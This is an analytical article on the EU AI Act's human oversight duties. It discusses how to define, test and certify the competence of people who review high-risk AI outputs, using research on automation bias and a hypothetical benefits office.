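# Specifying and certifying the competences of people who oversee high-risk AI

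## What the law asks of overseers and what a certificate must show

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what a system does and steps in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, requires this oversight for high-risk AI, a legal class of systems whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of these systems are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, biometric identification and access to public benefits. The rest are AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

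Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. The deployer assigns overseers, who monitor the system's outputs or operation and intervene when needed. The Act requires overseers to be competent but specifies no test or pass mark. A benefits office or a hospital can therefore appoint overseers in good faith and have little to show a regulator beyond course attendance records.

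### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists, in paragraph 4, what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and monitor its operation, which includes noticing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
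- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the operation, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

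An assessor could confirm some of these abilities in an afternoon. A drill can test whether an overseer is able to stop the system, and questions about interpreting an output usually have a right answer. Monitoring is harder to judge because overseers can show that they notice malfunctions only when one occurs. Overriding is hard to judge for a different reason. An overseer who rejects every output uses the power to override as fully as one who rejects only the wrong outputs, but provides no useful oversight.

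Item (b) is the weakest of the five because it calls only for awareness. A person can explain automation bias and still approve a bad recommendation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical paper on liability for AI-assisted work, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the clinicians went wrong. But they were trained professionals doing a familiar kind of task, and their training did not remove the bias. A certificate that only copied the wording of Article 14(4) would attest to the overseer's awareness, but the person affected by the decision needs the overseer to catch the error.

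Article 14(5) adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

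A second reviewer helps most when the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm the same false match only one time in 25. If both rely on the same confidence score, that rate rises towards one in five. Each reviewer's competence is therefore no less important under double verification, but Article 14(5), like the rest of the Act, does not define it.

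### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them into the system where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to apply | Applies the identified measures and is free to organise its own staff and resources for this |
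| Overseers | Supplies a system that enables the five abilities | Assigns people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Use | Supplies instructions for use | Follows the instructions, monitors operation, and suspends use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Records | Designs the system to generate logs | Keeps the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

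Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, and the natural reading is that one does not stand in for the other, since a person can complete an organisation's training without becoming competent. Authority and support depend on the workplace, specifically on whether the overseer may overrule the system without asking a manager and whether there is time to read the file. An examination of the individual therefore cannot establish either.

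Neither the provider nor the deployer has an express duty to test the overseer. The provider knows where the system tends to fail but seldom meets the people who will oversee it, while the deployer knows those people and their work but often knows little about the system. Article 26(2) binds the deployer, so the deployer is responsible if an overseer proves unfit. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise oversight, so it can adopt an assessment even though none is prescribed.

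### When the duties apply

These obligations do not apply yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date for high-risk obligations, but Bauer reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Official Journal text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms this. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The legislators cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

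Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits agency that puts a system into service in the autumn of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires a competent overseer.

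The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, the general duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden, particularly on smaller firms.

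Article 26(2) contains no such disclaimer. An organisation that cites a general AI literacy course to show its overseers' competence is offering evidence for a different duty, which is now much weaker.

### Draft standards and the Spanish guide

Official guidance could still define "necessary competence". The Omnibus requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, among other subjects. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation in May 2026 on how to classify systems, and guidelines on the obligations will follow. Bauer notes that under the draft classification guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human overseer who is unable to overturn its output.

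Technical standards are the other candidate. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Until early 2026, the most relevant draft was prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a February article by the German electrical engineering association, reported that under this draft the provider's instructions for use would include competency requirements for the people the deployer designates.

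The European standards bodies have since split the draft. The May 2026 version of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry ran until 7 October. Providers cannot rely on prEN 18229-3 for the presumption of conformity because it is not yet a harmonised standard.

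The table of contents from DIN includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, on testing for it, and on training material for designated persons. Only the section on remote biometric identification has a separate clause on competency requirements for reviewers, next to one on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. According to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, its main readers are organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft therefore probably doesn't contain a ready-made test that deployers could use on their own staff. A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, was also out for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but it offers guidance on oversight and not a certification scheme.

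Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has gone further than the standards bodies on assessment. *Companies developing compliance with requirements*, its non-binding guide last revised in December 2025, recommends that training for high-risk systems include "an evaluation model" to check that people have learned what they were taught. It also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether its overseers notice.

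The provider would supply this function and confine it to test environments, because an error planted in live operation could become a real one. The deployer would run it before release and again as training, then analyse the responses. One of the guide's examples is a system that proposes amounts of public aid. In forced error mode, it suggests a range that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must spot the mismatch, mark it as an error and enter the correct range. AESIA recommends that, in ordinary operation, an official validate each proposal and the system record both the proposal and the official's final decision. This record would show how often overseers depart from the system's proposals, but not whether they were right to do so.

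The idea is sound, but the guide leaves out most of what a test needs. It gives no number of cases and no pass mark, and it treats catching a single error as showing that an official is vigilant enough. An official who misses half of all wrong outputs would pass a one-case test half the time. The examples also contain only wrong outputs, so an official who distrusted everything would do very well.

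### Checklists and empirical tests

The Spanish proposal involves an underlying choice about how to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a range of options, from checklists to empirical tests, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Examples include whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, whether the overseer has had adequate training on the system's capacities and limits, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and auditors know how to use them, but oversight can still fail when every box is ticked. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could go on to specify particular skills or the longest permissible shift, and how often an auditor should repeat the audit.

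In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong or problematic outputs, intervene when necessary, and override accurately. The same method can compare two interfaces, or two kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers more. These tests provide evidence about effectiveness, but they take considerable resources, including people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the study and interpret the results. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, because overseeing a self-driving vehicle calls for sustained vigilance, while overseeing a hiring system may call for ethical judgement. A software update or a change of personnel may also make a new test necessary.

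Some errors are also hard to test for because people disagree about what counts as an error. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so a recommendation may be unfair under one definition and acceptable under another. To plant an unfair recommendation in a test file, an assessor must first choose a definition and defend that choice, which isn't necessary for an error with a known right answer, such as a miscalculated income.

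Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test where a checklist gives no clear result. That order seems wrong for competence, because a checklist can give a clear result when every overseer has a training record but nobody has ever watched them handle a wrong output. It would make more sense to choose the method by what is being checked. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists or that the overseer has written authority to overrule the system, but a test is needed to establish whether the overseer detects errors, even when the records are complete.

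This is a position paper, with no data on how often checklists and tests disagree. It also covers the whole oversight arrangement, including the interface and the working conditions. A certificate for one person covers less, so a test of that person can be smaller than the studies the paper describes. The paper is surely right, though, that without a standard almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one possible.

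Bauer is more pessimistic, arguing that a regulator can observe that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person is capable of oversight. Bauer adds that this capability decays when the system works well and the overseer rarely has anything to correct, and concludes that only a promise to pay when oversight fails can credibly certify it. The premise about decay is serious and is a reason for certificates to expire. The claim that capability cannot be observed goes too far. It holds in ordinary operation, where nobody knows which outputs were wrong, but testing an overseer on cases with known errors reveals part of the capability.

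### Competence, performance and what a certificate states

Competence is the ability to do a defined task to a stated standard. An assessor can't observe it directly and has to infer it from performance, which is what a person did with certain cases on a certain day. How much a certificate can show depends on that inference.

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with different assessors, cases or occasions. If an overseer catches eight of ten wrong outputs in one set of cases and five of ten in a similar set, the first score alone is a poor basis for a decision. Using more cases or assessors usually makes scores more reliable, but it also makes the assessment more expensive.

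Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. A multiple-choice quiz on automation bias may be highly reliable, with the same people scoring well every time, and still give little support to the conclusion that they reject wrong recommendations. It does support the conclusion that they know what automation bias is. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without stating the intended conclusion.

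Even a reliable test with realistic cases shows only what a person can do under test conditions. An overseer who finds the errors when there is half an hour for each file may miss them when there are five minutes per file and a queue. The "necessary support" required by Article 26(2) therefore matters too, since a deployer can hire a competent person and then arrange the work so that they can't use their competence.

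A certificate therefore differs from proof of attendance, which records that a named person was present at a course or clicked through to the end of it. Proof of attendance is evidence only of training, which Article 26(2) does require. A certificate here means a formal statement, based on assessment, that a named person meets a standard for a defined task and period. The draft third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, similarly describes certification as a way of giving assurance that a person meets the requirements of a certification scheme. Giving that assurance requires stated requirements and an assessment against them.

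A certificate for an overseer therefore has to state the task, the AI system, the standard, and the dates it is valid. It should also let readers find out how the overseer was assessed, since "competent to oversee AI" could be based on a test on two hundred cases with known errors or on a twenty-minute video. The issuer's identity and accreditation affect how much outsiders will trust the certificate, but they cannot make up for a missing assessment.

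The AI Act regulates certificates for AI systems but does not provide for certificates of overseer competence. A regulator could still find that a certified overseer was not competent for the work in question. The certificate gives a deployer evidence of competence, which is one of the four things Article 26(2) requires. For authority and support, the deployer will have to show how it organises the overseer's work.

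## Deciding whether a person can do the oversight task at all

Before anyone can certify an overseer for a task, somebody has to define the task and check that a competent person could do it. If overseers never see the income records they need, or have only forty seconds per file, assessors learn nothing about a candidate who fails a test of the real job. A pass would be worse, because the test probably left out whatever makes the job impossible.

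### Defining the task

Researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy worked on this problem at a seminar in 2025. Their paper (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

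The framework has at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person monitors individual outputs and can change or stop one before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, as when a developer notices that a model's accuracy has drifted and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. One person can hold several of these roles, but each requires different information. Even a highly skilled reviewer who sees one application at a time can't tell that the system refuses one group twice as often as another.

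Oversight can also have three aims, each harder than the last:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection:** the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** the person rejects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

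If an organisation justifies human review by promising better decisions than the AI would make alone, it needs evidence of this synergy.

Overseers without a clear task tend to invent one. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing marks. On reflection, they found checking a subset more achievable, and they singled out tests with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. A task definition should state in advance which outputs the overseer checks, for what risk, and with what aim.

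Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might both fail to take responsibility. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

### A go or no-go check

According to the same paper, overseers can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and they can detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the capability to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

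Before assessing a candidate's skill, a deployer can use five questions to check the workplace and the system.

| Condition | Question | Example of a no-go |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the overseer see evidence other than the AI's output? | The screen shows only a recommendation and a confidence score |
| Time | Does the workload leave time to examine that evidence? | Staff can meet their quota only by accepting most outputs unread |
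| Authority | Can the overseer override or stop the system without penalty? | Each override lowers the overseer's productivity figures |
| Workable intervention | Would the available action prevent the harm in time? | A benefit stops weeks before anyone reviews the decision |
| Detectable errors | Can able people find the wrong outputs when the other conditions hold? | Experienced staff accept wrong outputs about as often as right ones |

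A single "no" should halt the process, because meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, an overseer with unlimited time but no authority can't prevent anything. Authority also has to exist in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as overriding that "carries no career cost under a throughput metric", a stricter condition than written permission.

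Inspecting the workplace can answer the first four questions. The fifth needs a small trial in which a few of the most able staff review cases with known errors, first with the full file and ample time, then under ordinary conditions. If they fail even with ample time, the available evidence probably can't reveal the errors, and training more candidates is unlikely to help. If they fail only under ordinary conditions, the deployer should look at the workload or the interface. The trial should focus most on the errors that are hardest to check, since people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

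### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

The trial should also compare decisions after review with the AI's own decisions, because a reviewer can spoil correct outputs as well as fix wrong ones. Research on this question long relied on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

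People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as usually happens in human review.

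One set of experiments in that analysis used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own judgment.

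Most of that evidence concerns older kinds of AI, and the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, did not show the overall loss (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). The same team has since published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find and code the studies. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The gain over people alone was similar (g = 0.53), but the loss against the better of the person or the AI working alone was larger (g = −0.35).

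Only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI working alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results also vary widely between studies, so one can't predict from the average what will happen in a particular office. Still, the loss matters more for oversight than the gain. If the alternative to human review is to let the AI's output stand, a reviewer may do better with AI than without it and still not improve on that output.

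The most relevant experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. The researchers gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without AI suggestions answered 49% correctly. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%. When the chatbot was 96–100% accurate, caseworkers answered about 76% correctly, which was still about 20 points below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

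On the questions that the researchers used to compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. On the easy questions among them, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a poor one. The correlation between their estimate of its accuracy and the true figure was 0.04.

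These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers perform when they check suggestions from memory alone. An official with the file and the regulations might do better. But AI is already competitive with people on this material. The leading model answered about 77% of the questions correctly on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a separate test on the same food programme, though the two sets of questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

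Studies in other fields mostly found similar results. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary.

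Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

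### When review helps

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right, a reviewer who corrects 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly changes 40 correct recommendations lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. If only 800 were right, the same rates would mean correcting 120 errors and introducing about 34, which would raise accuracy from 80% to almost 89%.

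Review is likely to lower accuracy when the system is usually right and the reviewer has little independent evidence. It is more likely to help when the reviewer is the better judge of those cases or knows something the system doesn't. Combining human and AI judgments can also help when people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only one kind. Combining judgments differs from oversight, where one person checks an answer they have already seen.

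Another option is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this produced a 3% improvement over the AI alone, while showing raters all of the AI assistant's output made them less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain on a wider range of tasks. Combining the answers of online participants with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. Specialists might do better than these participants, but newer models probably make fewer errors for them to find.

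AI can also help reviewers do their own checks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than without it. Because the comparison is with unaided people, this is evidence that the tool helps reviewers, but it doesn't settle whether a reviewer improves on the AI.

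Some errors do far more harm than others, so a reviewer who catches wrongful refusals but occasionally introduces an error into a small payment may reduce harm even if overall accuracy falls slightly. A deployer can reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should say so before the trial and state which errors it considers most serious.

### Could a certificate make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known critique of human oversight, examines 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, partly because agencies tend to adopt algorithms that outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to check them. Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe and move responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who operate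 it.

Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the operators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leadership had chosen to use it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

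A certificate could make both problems worse. An agency could cite its certified overseers as proof that the system is safe, and after an error it could say that the overseer was certified and should have caught it. Blaming the overseer would be especially unfair if they had far less time per file at work than in the test.

A failed check must therefore have consequences for the system. If nobody can detect the system's errors, the deployer should improve it, change the conditions of review or stop using it, and nobody should be certified for that task in the meantime. Green proposes a similar remedy, in which agencies would have to make a written case that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

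The reply works only if the check binds someone who can withdraw the system. A deployer that has already paid for the system has a reason to find that all five conditions hold, so an outside assessor should at least see the trial results. The certificate should also record the working conditions assumed in the check. If the deployer later halves the time per file, the certificate no longer covers the work, and the record shows who made the change.

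One part of the objection still holds. Green points out that a system can be accurate and still violate rights or entrench inequality, and that effective oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. Testing overseers cannot resolve this problem. An agency has to decide separately, and first, whether to use the system at all.

### What an overseer can still contribute

The AI Act will require high-risk AI in the EU to have a human overseer even when people can't improve on the AI's judgement. In that case, the deployer can give the overseer a different job. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although that analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement.

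Local facts are the clearest case. An official can see that an applicant's recent payslip contradicts the income in the database, even if the official is no better than the system at applying the income rule. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But people tend to give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so it makes sense to have the overseer record the facts before the recommendation appears. Studies that Green reviews found that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output can improve how they use it.

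An overseer can also consider legal limits by asking whether the system is applying the rule now in force, whether the case falls within its intended use, and whether the law calls for individual discretion. Green argues that algorithms should play a smaller part the more discretion a decision requires, even when their predictions are trustworthy. A correct prediction isn't enough to determine what an official should do if the law also requires them to consider hardship.

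The overseer can also stop the system. If it has refused every application since a software update, an overseer who notices this can suspend it and call in the people responsible for systemic oversight without knowing the right answer in each case. This resembles handover, the least demanding of the three aims, but it still requires authority and enough familiarity with the work to continue without the system. Since people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, automatic alerts should support them. A certificate for this narrower job should name the facts, legal limits and stopping conditions it covers, and should not claim that the holder can detect errors in the AI's judgement.

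## Writing the list of observable skills

If a task passes that check, the deployer can start listing what an overseer must be able to do. Many such lists begin with phrases like "understands the system's limitations" or "is aware of the risk of over-reliance". An assessor can't use either phrase, because nobody can directly observe understanding or awareness. One assessor might accept a candidate's remark that AI makes mistakes, while another might expect the candidate to predict which files the system will get wrong.

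### From a requirement to a behaviour

In a hypothetical municipal benefits office, a caseworker validates an AI system's recommendations. Applicants for a monthly benefit for low-income households send in a form with their payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement. The system processes these documents and recommends granting a stated amount, refusing the application or asking for more documents. It also displays a confidence score and a few reasons. The caseworker can open the whole file, and must accept the recommendation, change it or pass the case to a senior colleague before any decision goes out.

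Suppose the system is known to count one-off payments as regular income. An applicant earns €1,200 a month, and the latest payslip includes €600 in back pay. The system records a monthly income of €1,800, which is over the €1,500 limit, and recommends refusal. The list can now replace "understands the system's limitations" with a skill an assessor can observe: given a payslip with a one-off payment, the caseworker subtracts that payment from the monthly income, recalculates and reverses the refusal. Two assessors watching the same caseworker should agree on whether this happened.

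The same process can work for other requirements. The writer starts with an error the system makes or could make, asks what a capable caseworker would do about it, and describes that action with a verb such as "recalculates", "rejects" or "refers". The provider's instructions for use should mention some of these errors. Others will come from decisions overturned on appeal and from the trial in which the office's most able staff looked for wrong outputs.

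Some items on the list will demand more than others. Medical educators often use Miller's pyramid, which has four levels: knowing something, knowing how to apply it, showing how in a simulation, and doing it in real work. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its list of AI skills on these levels. A caseworker who can say that the system miscounts back pay is on the first level. One who corrects the mistake in a test file has reached the third, and the fourth can be shown only on live files. On automation bias, Article 14(4) requires only awareness, which belongs on the first level.

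### What existing frameworks offer

Medicine has produced many competency lists for people who work with AI. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review of proposals for medical schools, found 54 publications from 22 countries and extracted 564 statements about what students should learn. Most of the sources were editorials or opinion pieces. Critical appraisal of AI outputs came up repeatedly, so there is wide agreement that it matters, but an assessor still needs to know which observable actions demonstrate it.

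A white paper on clinical competency reviewed 445 studies and 23 existing frameworks, including one from the British National Health Service. The summary *Clinical competency in the age of AI* reports that, for frontline users, the frameworks largely reduced the most safety-critical skills, such as appraising AI recommendations, detecting biased outputs and escalating problems, to awareness statements. The requirements were therefore vaguest for the people who see each output and could stop a bad one.

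*From Agents to Governance* (Cao et al., 2026) comes closer to what an assessor needs. It proposes three tiers of skills for clinicians who use language models. The first, for all clinicians, covers safe use, including checking outputs and protecting patient data. The second is for a smaller group of expert users, who evaluate how well a system performs across groups of patients. The third is for leaders, who set policy and decide when to change or withdraw a system.

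Each skill is paired with an observable action. For example, a frontline clinician detects and corrects an invented reference or a wrong dose in an AI draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory data and trusted guidelines. An assessor could test this by planting a wrong dose in a draft and watching whether the clinician catches and corrects it. This description is a good model for a benefits office because it specifies both the error and where to check for it.

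The division into tiers suits an overseer less well. Cao and colleagues place interpreting uncertainty and the system's explanations in the second tier, which most clinicians would never reach. But the benefits caseworker sees a confidence score on every file, and under Article 14(4) any overseer should be able to interpret the output. Some first-tier skills, such as writing good prompts, are irrelevant to a caseworker whose system doesn't accept prompts. It makes more sense to borrow the form of these behaviours than to copy the list.

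None of this has been tested much. Cao and colleagues present their framework as a viewpoint and call for expert-consensus studies and trials at several centres. An earlier list, *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023), came from interviews with 15 experts. The list in *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came from 23 articles that a single reviewer had selected. McGrath, Kim and colleagues found that most training was short, was not reinforced later and gave little attention to how far clinicians should trust AI.

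Cai and colleagues went furthest. They asked 24 experts in Singapore which skills mattered, had nine educators rate a training programme in two anonymous rounds, and tried one module on 28 people. The participants said they were satisfied and moderately confident. Nobody measured whether they caught more errors afterwards, so even this framework rests mainly on expert opinion. Experts are probably right that overseers should verify outputs, but their agreement can't show that people who meet the framework actually verify them.

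### Nine skills and how to see them

The table below combines the abilities in Article 14(4) with the more concrete behaviours in the medical frameworks. Nobody has validated these nine skills as a set, so an office should test them on its own files before relying on them.

| Skill | Observable behaviour | Evidence | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating where the system fails | Names the kinds of case this system gets wrong and what to check in each | Answers about sample files, given before the output appears | Says only that AI can make mistakes |
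| Checking inputs | Compares the data the system used with the original documents | A log of documents opened; files with a planted data error | Reads the system's reasons but never opens the payslip |
| Forming an independent view, where the task needs one | Records a finding before seeing the recommendation | The first finding, with its time, beside the final decision | Changes the finding to match the AI without new evidence |
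| Verifying outside the AI | Confirms the deciding fact or rule in a source the AI did not write or select | A note of the source and the passage | Asks the same AI whether it is sure |
| Telling wrong outputs from right ones | Rejects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone | Decisions on a mixed set of cases with known answers | Accepts, or rejects, nearly everything |
| Reading uncertainty correctly | Explains what a confidence score covers and checks accordingly | Explanations of sample scores; checks made at high and low scores | Stops checking whenever the score is high |
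| Overriding and escalating | Corrects errors within their authority and refers others with a clear question | Observed cases, some beyond the overseer's authority | Notices an error but lets it stand, or refers every hard case |
| Stopping the system | Halts it when a stated condition occurs, alerts the person responsible and continues by hand | An unannounced drill in a test environment | Corrects the same fault file by file all morning |
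| Recording reasons | Writes down the evidence and the rule behind the decision | Notes that a colleague can follow without asking | Writes "agree with AI" |

Most systems log overrides, but counting them doesn't measure the fifth skill, because the count doesn't show whether the rejected advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time and overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were not very good at telling the two apart. Interfaces with more information changed how often people followed the AI but didn't improve this ability.

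A skill list that included only scepticism would encourage overseers to reject useful help from AI. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which a chatbot improved benefits caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios.

An assessor should also look at what the overseer puts in place of a wrong output. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts (more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to PsyPost) student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. They recorded how far each expert's revised mark was from the correct one. This measure can reveal a partial correction, which a count of changed marks would record as a success. In the benefits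 office, a caseworker who spots the back pay but removes only half of it has noticed the error but still reached the wrong amount.

The independent view is the only skill in the table with a condition attached, because it takes time and the evidence for it is mixed. It helps an assessor mainly by making the AI's influence visible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, counted automation bias only when wrong AI output overturned an initially correct judgement, which happened in about 7% of cases. Without the first judgement, the researchers couldn't have separated these errors from ones that people would have made anyway.

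Forming a view first doesn't necessarily produce better decisions, however. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A benefits office could reasonably require an independent finding for refusals and irregular incomes, where the facts are in the file and a mistake would have serious consequences, but not for routine renewals.

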